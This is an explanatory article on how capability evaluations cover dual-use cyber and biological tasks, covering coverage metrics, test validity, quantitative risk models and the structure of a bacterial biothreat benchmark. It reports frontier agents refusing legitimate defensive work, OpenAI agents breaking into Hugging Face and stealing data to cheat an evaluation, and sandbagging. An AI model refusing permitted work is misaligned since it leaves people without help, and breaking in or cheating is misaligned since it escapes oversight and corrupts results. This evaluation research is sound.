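# How AI capability evaluations cover dual-use tasks

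## Dual-use tasks, capability evaluations and the meaning of coverage

A dual-use task is one that has legitimate uses but could also advance a harmful project. Biologists and security engineers do such work every day, and AI systems now help them with much of it. Developers and governments therefore run capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it is inclined or permitted to do. One test is seldom enough to judge a system, so evaluators use an evaluation suite, a set of tests that together support one judgement, such as whether to release the system. Each question or challenge in the suite is called an item.

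To choose the items, evaluators need a task inventory, which is an organised list of the tasks that make up a job, an attack or a harmful project. Inventories list more tasks than suites test. Coverage is the share of an inventory's tasks, weighted or not, that a suite tests.

American policy has also applied the word "dual-use" to whole AI models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, takes its definition from Executive Order 14110. The order defines a dual-use model partly by the tasks it can do. The model must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

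### What makes a task dual-use

A written explanation of where and why a program mishandles its input can help the maintainers repair it, but an intruder who got the explanation first would know where to look. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 430 tasks built around such flaws, most of them from real software and a few from security competitions. In the first phase of each task, the AI system receives the source code, with no description of the flaw, and is told to find one and explain it. The researchers treat this phase as safe because the answer is an explanation and contains nothing an attacker could run.

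Later phases require more than an explanation, and it is harder to classify them as safe or risky. Dual use is a matter of degree, and even specialists with clear instructions disagree about the degree. Three security experts graded the middle phase of every task on a four-point scale, based on how much work a correct answer would leave for an attacker. Any two of them gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether the phase was safe or risky in 82.4% of comparisons.

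The biological example is troubleshooting a failed experiment. A student follows a protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, but gets no product. Someone experienced asks a few questions and works out which step went wrong. Laboratories depend on this skill, and so would anyone trying to make something dangerous from written instructions. This is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute counts troubleshooting among the technical barriers to biological misuse.

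A test of troubleshooting is fairly easy to build. For TroubleshootingBench, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each of which introduces a realistic mistake, such as blending a sample badly, and describes the failed result. The system has to identify and correct the mistake. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that several other benchmarks plant errors in the same way. Its own items are based instead on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments.

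On its own, the definition of a dual-use task covers almost everything, even checking spelling, which helps fraudsters. A threat model narrows it by describing who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. The route, called a harm pathway, is made up of the tasks that lead from intention to harm, whether in sequence or as alternatives. Most pathways have at least one bottleneck, a step at which attempts usually fail or become expensive. Help with that step matters much more than help with a step that anyone could manage. Carter Musheno makes this the test of danger in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. Under this test, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

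The same task can matter in one threat model and hardly at all in another. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers an official who worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might use AI to attack their own employer. General programming is not a critical capability in this case because the developers can already program, and neither is scouting the target from outside, because they work inside it. Both would be critical if the attacker were an untrained outsider.

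Inventories of dual-use tasks come from three kinds of sources. Experts can start from a threat model and list the tasks a harmful project would require. Records of real attacks show what attackers have done, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, organizes those records. Occupational data, such as the U.S. government's O*NET database, describe what people do in legitimate jobs, some of which include dual-use work.

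### Ability and willingness

A system that declines a request may still be able to carry it out. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, therefore separates capability evaluations from refusal testing and propensity evaluations in its *Best Practice* (2026). Refusal testing checks whether a system's safeguards hold, and propensity evaluations measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

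A model's success rate can be misleading without its refusal rate. Saebo and colleagues tested ten AI models, seven of which were closed, meaning that their developers keep the underlying parameters private. Five of the closed models refused every request that the researchers classed as unsafe, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rarely refused anything and had the highest checked success rates on safe requests, 62% to 68%. Some of the closed models may have scored lower because they declined more requests, not because they were worse at security work. The researchers attribute the open models' lead to permissiveness as well as ability.

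In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked frontier AI agents for help responding to a break-in that OpenAI agents had carried out during a cyber evaluation. The frontier agents refused critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. To a defender in that position, only the refusal matters, whatever the model is capable of, but in a capability evaluation a refusal is closer to missing data than to a wrong answer. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on during a test, and to rework their prompts to reduce refusals when they want to measure the most a system can do.

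### Why overall ability is not enough

General tests of knowledge take few resources to run and make a reasonable first screen. If a system fails questions much easier than anything in a harm pathway, evaluators can probably stop there. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends roughly this order, with more intensive tests if the first ones are inconclusive or point to a possible risk. A system's overall ability also gives some warning about tasks that nobody thought to list.

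Comparing AI systems with experts on biology questions cannot show which step AI has made easier, so it does not help officials choose between safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in December 2025, found that the best systems scored well above experts with doctorates on such questions. UK AISI considers knowledge far from sufficient for good laboratory support, so it also tests protocol writing and troubleshooting. It found systems up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting. This result is more useful to officials because it concerns a particular barrier. Musheno wants safeguards aimed at whichever barrier AI is weakening, such as screening of customers and orders by companies that make DNA, or restricted access to models with strong cyber skills.

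Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, has drawn the same conclusion. In a call for proposals in early 2025, it stated that it would rather fund tests of cyberattack skills than tests of general coding, and that it preferred tests of the bottlenecks in an attack to either.

Evaluators cannot test every task, so they have to draw conclusions about a broader capability from results on particular tasks. This inference is the task-to-capability mapping. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence about performance on another, even when the two look related.

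### The main test formats

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score because the system picks from a fixed set of answers and a program checks the choice against a key. ProtocolQA, an early troubleshooting test, has 82 such questions according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), all built on published protocols with a step altered or left out. A correct choice gets the same score whether it comes from understanding, elimination or a guess.

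In an open-answer test, the system writes its own diagnosis, and an expert or a second AI model grades it using a rubric that sets explicit criteria for each scoring level. Such a test is harder to pass by luck, but grading it consistently is also more difficult.

An agent challenge gives the system a computer, tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. The usual cybersecurity version is "capture the flag", in which the system must find a hidden piece of text and submit it as proof of success.

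A simulated network, sealed off from the outside world, extends this to several connected machines, so the system has to link a series of steps and deal with what it finds along the way. Evaluators can also have another AI model play the people who work on the network.

Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. One group works with the system and another without it, on tasks ranging from writing a plan to real laboratory work. One trial that CSIS cites put 153 people through a multistage laboratory exercise. The U.S. institute considers trials with human participants generally better evidence of real-world capability than expert review of a model's answers, and it considers laboratory trials the most expensive to run.

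A test becomes saturated when the strongest systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ProtocolQA was very difficult when it appeared in 2024, and its successor in *LABBench2* (2026) uses longer and more complex protocols to restore the difficulty. Some items also require the system to find the planted error in the published document itself.

Evaluators often cannot test the task that worries them because doing so would be dangerous, illegal or too expensive, so they use a safer or cheaper proxy task. For example, they can test laboratory work with a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one if both require the same skills. They can also test a single step of a long project. If a system does badly at a necessary step, that is a strong sign that it would do badly at the whole project, but success at that step does not show whether it can do the others.

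### Coverage as a number

Official guidance asks for coverage without defining it numerically. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, for instance, wants developers to explain how they judged that their list of threats had adequate coverage. A weighted share is the simplest way to turn the idea into a figure:

C = Σ(w·c) / Σw

Here w is a task's weight, and c is 1 if the suite tests the task and 0 if it does not. The sums run over every task in the inventory. With equal weights, C is the fraction of those tasks that the suite tests.

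This example uses an invented inventory of five tasks from a security team's work and a suite that tests the first three. Each column of weights adds up to 100.

| Task | c | Weight by frequency | Weight by potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise published security notices | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Write small scripts for routine jobs | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Sort through system logs | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Find an unknown flaw in software | 0 | 10 | 35 |
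| Check, with permission, whether a flaw would let an outsider in | 0 | 5 | 40 |

Unweighted coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Weighting each task by how often the team does it raises the same suite's coverage to (40 + 30 + 15)/100 = 85%. Weighting by the harm each task could contribute to if misused lowers it to (5 + 10 + 10)/100 = 25%. A suite that tested only the last two tasks would score 15% by frequency and 75% by harm.

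Weighting by frequency suits someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do the job, while weighting by potential harm suits someone deciding whether to release it. Harm weights rest on expert judgement, though, and are much easier to dispute than a count. Multiplying the two columns row by row combines them, and is a crude analogue of the U.S. institute's request that developers estimate both the likelihood of a harm and its impact. The products are 200, 300, 150, 350 and 200, so coverage is 650/1,200, or about 54%. A more careful version would lower the weight of any task for which attackers already have good tools, since the AI system adds little there.

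The figure also depends on how finely the inventory divides the work into tasks. Splitting the last task into two lowers unweighted coverage from 60% to 50%, even though the suite and the work have not changed. Harm-weighted coverage stays at 25% if the two new tasks share the old weight of 40 between them. An unweighted percentage therefore means little to a reader who has not seen the inventory.

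Under the formula, a single item is enough to give a task a 1, even if that item is easy or saturated. Gekker and colleagues are much stricter. In their view, a suite that covers finding software flaws should vary the type of flaw, the setting and the programming language, and its tests should overlap so that a lucky or unlucky result shows up. Letting c take values between 0 and 1 would partly address this, but it would require another judgement call.

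*CyberDualEval* has a version of this problem in its first phase. It can record for all 430 tasks whether a system agrees to look for a flaw, but it can check whether the explanation is right for only 190. So c is 1 for every task in a study of refusals, but for only 44% of them in a capability evaluation. C depends only on the suite and the inventory, so it would be the same even if a system failed every item. A suite with perfect coverage can still mislead if its items require a different skill from the real task.

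## How test results support a capability claim, and where the inference breaks

A score measures performance on test items, and a claim about capability goes well beyond that. A developer might find that its new model passes 80% of a cyber suite and conclude that the model could carry out a certain kind of attack. That conclusion depends on five assumptions: that the task inventory behind the suite is complete, that the tested tasks represent the inventory, that the proxy tasks resemble the real ones, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, and that results on separate tasks combine into a capability. A developer that concludes from a low score that its model is harmless relies on the same five assumptions.

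Psychologists and personnel testers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they distinguish two kinds of validity. A test has content validity when its items fairly sample the job or subject. A hiring test for electricians that asked only about wiring diagrams would lack content validity, since much of the job is finding faults. A test has construct validity when its scores reflect the ability the testers want to measure. If the electricians' test were written in dense legal English, it might mostly measure reading ability.

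Coverage roughly measures content validity because it compares the suite with the inventory. Construct validity requires other evidence. Open Philanthropy made construct validity a condition for the tests it offered to fund. It set a demanding standard, that scores should reflect real-world performance whether strong or weak, but acknowledged that this is often difficult to assess.

### How each assumption can fail

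If an inventory leaves out a step that every attempt needs, risk looks too high, because the AI system is never tested on a step it might fail. Leaving out an entire alternative route makes risk look too low, because nobody checks whether the system could take it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to state and defend the assumption that the inventory is complete, along with similar assumptions. They think evaluators might be able to defend it where the danger is human misuse, but expect this to be much harder for AI systems acting on their own, which may notice routes that people miss.

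Even with a complete inventory, evaluators tend to test what is easy to test. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, considered two dozen cyber benchmarks for a model of real attacks and kept two. They rejected most of the others because the questions were multiple choice or because an AI model did the grading. Neither of the two they kept tests social engineering (deceiving people), although some of the attacks in the model begin with it. A gap like this can make risk look too high or too low, depending on how good the system is at the missing tasks. AI systems already write convincing personal messages, so this gap is more likely to make risk look too low.

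Random sampling would help predict a system's performance only on the set of tasks sampled. As Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. This inference does not extend to the tasks real attackers face, because those are not drawn from the set.

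Proxy tasks can make risk look too low or too high. Failing a proxy is reassuring only if the real task requires the ability that the proxy tests. If there is an unforeseen way to do the real task without that ability, the result understates the risk. A proxy can also overstate risk by being tidier than the real work. For example, a system can rely on a capture-the-flag challenge having a solution, and one that does well under those conditions may do poorly in a real company's network.

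Poor testing usually makes risk look too low. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, could exploit 5% of one common type of software flaw in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Google researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. According to Barnett and Thiergart, its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

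Scores can overstate ability too. Evaluators may be better at getting an AI system to perform than the criminals in the threat model would be. The system may also cheat. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing, according to CSIS. Answers obtained this way are weak evidence of the skills the items were written to test, although the break-in itself was strong evidence of cyber capability.

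The last assumption is that results on separate tests show whether a system can do the whole task. A system may pass ten tests, each with a clear goal and everything laid out in advance, and then fail when it has to work out for itself what to do next. Its separate scores would then overstate the risk. For this reason, Open Philanthropy wanted high scores to require a system to identify the necessary subtasks and link them without supervision. A system that narrowly fails every component can also be more dangerous than its scores suggest, because AI models pick up skills from the material in front of them as they work. Barnett and Thiergart give this as one reason why failing the components does not show that a system cannot do the whole task.

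### What one untested task can do to an estimate

How results combine depends on whether a project needs all the tasks or can succeed through any one of them. Both examples below use invented numbers and assume the tasks are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another.

In the first example, a project has ten necessary steps. The suite tests nine of them, and the AI system succeeds at each 95% of the time. At the untested step, it succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of completing the project is

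0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.63 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

An evaluator who saw only the tested steps would estimate the chance of completing the project at 63%, about twenty times too high, even though the suite covers 90% of the steps. The scores could also mislead the evaluator about later progress. If the system became perfect at all nine tested steps, its scores would rise, but its chance of completing the project would rise only to 5%. If it instead reached 50% on the untested step, that chance would jump to about 32% and no score would change.

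In the second example, there are three alternative routes and the suite tests two. The system has a 2% chance of success on each tested route, so the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, or about 4%.

The untested route has a 50% chance, which changes the calculation to

1 − (0.98² × 0.50) ≈ 0.52, or about 52%.

Here, an estimate based only on the tested routes understates the risk by a factor of thirteen. The calculation assumes that an attacker can try all three routes. An attacker who has time for only one, and knows which is best, has a 50% chance of success.

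The steps or routes in a real task are rarely independent, because a skilled attacker does well at most steps and a well-defended target blocks most routes. Dependence makes little difference in these two examples. Regardless of how the steps or routes are related, the chance of completing all ten steps cannot exceed the 5% chance of the weakest, and the chance that at least one route works must lie between 50% and 54%. Dependence matters much more in a project with many moderately difficult steps. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is about 11% when the steps are independent, but 80% when the attempts that succeed at one step succeed at all of them.

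### Finding a capability and ruling one out

In the simplest safety argument, evaluators use an AI system to try every route to harm that they can think of. If none works, they conclude that the system does not increase the risk of misuse. That conclusion is wrong if an attacker has even one working idea that the evaluators missed. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the argument is sound only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding routes and at getting the system to help.

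They think evaluators could meet this standard in principle, but consider it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short. A developer can give evaluators a version of the model without safety training, or let them train it further on dangerous tasks, and can deny both to the public. But if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters, attackers can do the same, so the safety argument then depends on the developer's security.

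The standard also rises with the opponent's skill. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a government's hackers, and they cannot easily find out how far behind they are because governments keep that information secret. Such hackers might not bother with an AI system that is worse than they are, unless it lets them automate work on a scale they could not otherwise manage.

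Evaluations can still be useful because finding a capability is much easier than proving that a system lacks it, as Barnett and Thiergart accept. When a system completes a task, its developer knows that it can do at least that much and that safeguards must be strong enough for that ability. The test cannot show how much stronger the safeguards should be.

Even a positive result can be misread. In the ten-step example, the evaluators have firm evidence of nine abilities but almost no evidence that the system can complete the project. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a system could cause serious harm. Such a test has to include the most difficult steps, which are often the ones evaluators would prefer to replace with proxies.

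Developers also want to know what models they have not built yet will be able to do. They look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks these precursors, developers take that as a sign that they can safely continue development. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show that the easier ability must come first. Even if it does, the dangerous one may follow before the next round of testing.

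If tests can detect danger but cannot rule it out, Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify*, the burden of proof should fall on developers. They propose that developers publish the assumptions behind any safety case based on evaluations, that outside experts review those assumptions, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. They also believe that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so applying their rule strictly would halt some development now, whatever the test scores were.

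### Distance to harm

An AI system that is dangerous in one person's hands can be nearly useless in another's. Musheno's guide for CSIS explains the difference using a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder's rungs are what the actor needs to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and equipment. Most actors already have some of the rungs, and AI adds some more. The rungs still missing are the actor's remaining distance to harm. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm behind it is not necessarily worse.

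One of Musheno's examples is an experiment published in August 2026. Researchers used AI models of genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A test of the AI models alone would have recorded an impressive new ability, but the researchers also had specially adapted models, filtering software, DNA synthesis and a laboratory to screen the results. Musheno doubts that a novice will soon be able to use such models to make a biological weapon, but thinks a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider could gain more.

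He therefore wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a given system. He also wants them to report which physical obstacles remain, how much human help the system needed, and whether the same ability would strengthen the defence. This helps correct the mistake of reading a score as a level of danger. But the ladder doesn't show how much each rung matters, so all the rungs look equally important, whereas in the ten-step example the one untested step matters more than the other nine together.

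### Turning scores into probabilities

Modellers use quantitative risk models to estimate how test results relate to the risk of harm. They divide a harm pathway into steps, give each step a probability of success, and estimate how that probability changes as AI systems do better on tests. Few direct measurements of that change exist, so modellers ask experts for estimates.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how an AI system's benchmark performance would affect a criminal group's chance of success at one step of an attack on a large company, creating the malware. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They then presented five challenges from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved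 the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI system could solve. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that had saturated Cybench.

The wide upper range hides a split between the experts' two discussion groups. For the hardest challenge, the three usable answers from one group were 70%, 70% and 75%, while both usable answers from the other were 38%. The average is about 58%, which no expert gave. The more worried group thought that an AI system able to solve such challenges would make up for the criminals' limited skills. The other group argued that real malware development is messier than a set of isolated puzzles, and that few people know how to use an AI system effectively for it.

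The disagreement was about construct validity, so more puzzles of the same kind would not have settled it. Murray and colleagues drew the same conclusion and called for tests closer to the real task, including uplift trials. Only seven experts in their sample answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misreading what was asked. The experts talked only within their own groups, so they may also have influenced one another towards a shared answer.

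The larger study by Murray and colleagues, led from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In each, the expected damage is the product of four quantities:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the individual steps. The researchers took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK. Experts estimate each step's chance assuming the previous step succeeded, so the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent. Where either of two techniques would be enough, the model adds their chances and subtracts the chance that both succeed, which it calculates by assuming the techniques are independent.

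To connect a test score to the model, the researchers convert it into the hardest task that the system can solve. This is awkward because AI systems do not pass tasks in strict order of difficulty. For BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, the researchers ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, relying mainly on an AI model's judgement. They add up the ranks of the tasks that a system has solved, so a system that solved tasks 2, 5 and 9 scores 16. The ranks of the five easiest tasks add up to 15, and including task 6 would exceed 16, so the researchers would treat this system as able to solve everything up to task 5.

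The expert estimates follow a procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper that cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again, but they do not have to agree. A computer simulation repeatedly draws random values from the resulting distributions and multiplies them, so that the total reflects the uncertainty about each step.

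This takes a lot of expert time. A single attack scenario required 50 estimates from each person, and nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. These nine covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For all nine scenarios, including that one, the researchers also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different specialists.

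The table gives some of the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario. The figures without AI are the researchers' own baseline, drawn from industry data and reviewed by an expert. Each entry gives the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the malicious software | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
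| Spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Success of the whole attack | see below | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Total annual damage | see below | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

For the world without AI, Murray and colleagues multiplied their best guesses and got a 6.4% chance of success and damage of $102m a year. The table's 1.6% chance with AI is not comparable with that 6.4%, because it is the most likely value of a product, which generally differs from the product of the most likely values. The table therefore doesn't show that AI lowers the chance of success. To measure the effect of AI, the researchers compared averages and found that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

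The ranges are very wide. With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for annual damage is almost 200 times the bottom. Even this range may understate the uncertainty, because the simulated experts disagreed less with each other than the human experts did. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

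In the other two scenarios, the AI of October 2025 appears to reduce risk, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But some of the apparent reduction is a product of the method, because the simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same.

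Neither benchmark covers negotiation, so the researchers linked the payment step to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography challenges give some indication of how well an attacker could lock the victim's files. They acknowledged that the fit was poor. In the payment row, the most likely chance of payment falls from 34% to 30% as the AI gets better, which is probably noise.

Some of the model's simplifications bias its risk estimates in a known direction. It assumes that attackers get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve in response, which both make risk look too high. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and may give too little weight to rare disasters, which experts find hard to work into an average. These omissions make risk look too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, they consider the estimates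 more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first or which steps most need a better test.

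## Task lists written by experts from threat models

A risk model can only include steps that somebody has listed. Cyber modellers can take these steps from records of attacks, but biological attacks are so rare that specialists mostly have to work them out from a threat model.

### From a decision to a suite

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to start even earlier, with the decision the results are meant to inform. In their example of the official worried about insider attacks, the decision is whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official cares only about the coming year and has authority over a single state, which shortens the list. If the state has no nuclear plants, for instance, nobody needs to write a scenario about attacking one.

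The threat model comes next, followed by the capabilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker. These usually remove a bottleneck, deal with the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Finally, the evaluators set a threshold at which each capability counts as dangerous. In the example, a system crosses the threshold if 10% of its attempts produce code that spreads through the employer's network and does damage, when tested against the kind of security products these employers use. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold before testing starts, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous does much more harm after the results are known.

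The threshold also guides how difficult the items should be. If every item is as hard as the threshold, two systems can fail all of them even though one is far closer to passing, so it helps to include some easier items that show progress. A limited budget can pay for thorough testing of one critical capability or a few tests of each part of the scenario, and the right balance depends on the decision. This is practitioners' advice, illustrated with examples, and Gekker and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether it produces better suites.

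A biological threat model can be just as specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives developers sample wording that describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Under this threat model, specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, which explains why a developer would test troubleshooting. The sample summary of the individual test names the threat model again, so a reader can see what the result is meant to be evidence of.

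### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Turning a threat model into a list of tasks takes a lot of work. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) describe how they did it for weapons made from bacteria.

One group of experts was dissatisfied with earlier biological benchmarks, partly because the questions were so unrelated that a total score could hide danger. In their example, a model fails 75% of a benchmark's questions, but the 25% it gets right happen to add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons task, so the low score understates the risk. The earlier benchmarks also seemed to focus on sophisticated attackers, although unskilled groups are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from AI help. The benchmarks also had little on the non-biological parts of an attack,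 such as choosing a target or avoiding the police.

The framework has five levels. A category is a broad area of activity, such as production, and an element is one part of a category. A task is a specific activity that contributes to an element. A query is a question that an attacker might ask to complete a task, and a prompt is the exact wording used to put that query to an AI model. Because every prompt belongs to a query, a task, an element and a category, evaluators can trace an answer back to the activity it would help, or add up results at any level.

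The researchers drafted the upper levels from their own earlier work and the literature, and ten biosecurity experts reviewed the draft. The reviewers' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and Johns Hopkins University. The revised version has 9 categories and 27 elements. The researchers call it a "schema" instead of the more usual "chain" because "chain" suggests a fixed order, and real projects can loop back to earlier steps or reach the same point by different routes.

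The same ten experts then listed the tasks, beginning with the elements they knew best and the tasks they considered most important. A task had to be specific to biological weapons, so buying equipment that any terrorist might want did not count. The experts also listed only tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years. The researchers then merged duplicates, which left 117 tasks.

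| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Selecting a target | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Choosing the pathogen | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponisation | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 |

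The experts labelled each task as either essential or "preferred but not necessary", meaning that it raises the chance of success but an attack could succeed without it. They also labelled tasks as technical or operational, and recorded each task's context, because some tasks arise in every project and others only with certain pathogens, objectives or routes. They then rated how much an AI model could help with each task, from not at all to extensively. The researchers treat this rating as a rough guide to where to spend effort.

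Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts were mostly graduate students with little or no training in biology, and their job was to ask what an untrained attacker would ask. This was sensible, because a microbiologist may no longer notice that a routine step needs explaining. At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote queries for each task, and five people did so for tasks on which AI might help extensively. The group wrote 2,991 queries, or about 26 per task.

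The researchers narrowed the list to 1,361 queries, fewer than half the original number. They dropped queries that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI, and merged those that asked the same thing. They set aside some entries that were so detailed that they were really prompts. They also removed questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate secretly, and kept them for a possible separate benchmark.

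Removing the general questions keeps the benchmark focused on biology, but an attacker needs answers to those questions too. Evaluators who use only the remaining queries would have to test separately whether an AI system gives general operational help, then consider the two sets of results together.

The researchers judged that the inventory's categories and elements add little to the existing biosecurity literature, but that the ordered list of tasks could serve as a blueprint. So they published a few sample tasks and restricted the full list to vetted users. They also withheld the details of the last four categories. People with a record of work in AI safety can request those details.

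### What 24% coverage would mean

The published counts are enough to calculate coverage for an imaginary suite. Suppose it tests every task in choosing the pathogen (8) and production (20), and nothing else. Its unweighted coverage is

(8 + 20) / 117 = 28/117 ≈ 24%.

By queries, the same suite covers 401 of 1,361, or 29%. By elements, it covers 6 of 27, or 22%.

None of these figures measures risk well. The suite has no item on acquisition, so an AI system that could solve an attacker's acquisition problems would get the same score as one that could not. Acquisition is also the largest category, and its 24 tasks cover several alternative routes. A suite could therefore leave out many of them and still test everything a particular attacker has to do, or include most of them and miss the one route that AI makes easier.

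The experts' labels would allow a better calculation of coverage, but Ackerman and colleagues do not publish the number of essential tasks. Suppose that 40 of the 117 tasks are essential. The suite would cover 45% of them if 18 fall in the two tested categories, but only 15% if 6 do. Unweighted coverage is 24% in both cases.

Even "essential" is a crude label because it does not single out the bottlenecks. Weights can make finer distinctions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that compared how much two rival AI models, Beam and Kimi K3, helped novices plan the production of a dangerous virus. Graders marked each plan pass or fail on 14 indicators, weighted by their importance to overall success. A plan that was right only on minor points would score lower than under a simple count. But a weighted sum still lets good marks on other steps make up for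 a missing step that would cause a real attempt to fail.

### From queries to a graded model

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts for testing AI models. The prompts came from a web-based writing exercise, existing benchmarks and red teaming, in which participants play the part of attackers. The researchers removed duplicates and weak prompts and checked whether each prompt could reveal uplift. The remaining 1,010 prompts make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3.

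The researchers checked for uplift using ordinary search tools and dropped prompts that anyone could easily answer with them. They kept prompts if the answer did not seem to be online, if a search gave a wrong answer, or if finding everything would have taken hours.

B3 also names dangerous pathogens instead of following the common practice of replacing them with safer ones. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argue that the replacement can mislead because AI models learn from what people have written. People have generally published less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common one, but they may have published far more about its history as a weapon. A model could therefore perform better or worse on the real pathogen than on the substitute. The researchers consider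 it safer to name real pathogens in B3 than in a multiple-choice test because B3 has no answer key that could leak, though this means experts have to read every answer.

In the pilot, the researchers ran B3 on one open model, which they do not name because they thought publicising its results could be hazardous. The model refused about 8% of the prompts. The researchers had tried to keep refusals low, but they would still expect a safe model to refuse most of B3. They discarded some nonsensical answers, which left 942. Fifteen experts, including microbiologists and specialists in covert operations, rated several hundred answers each.

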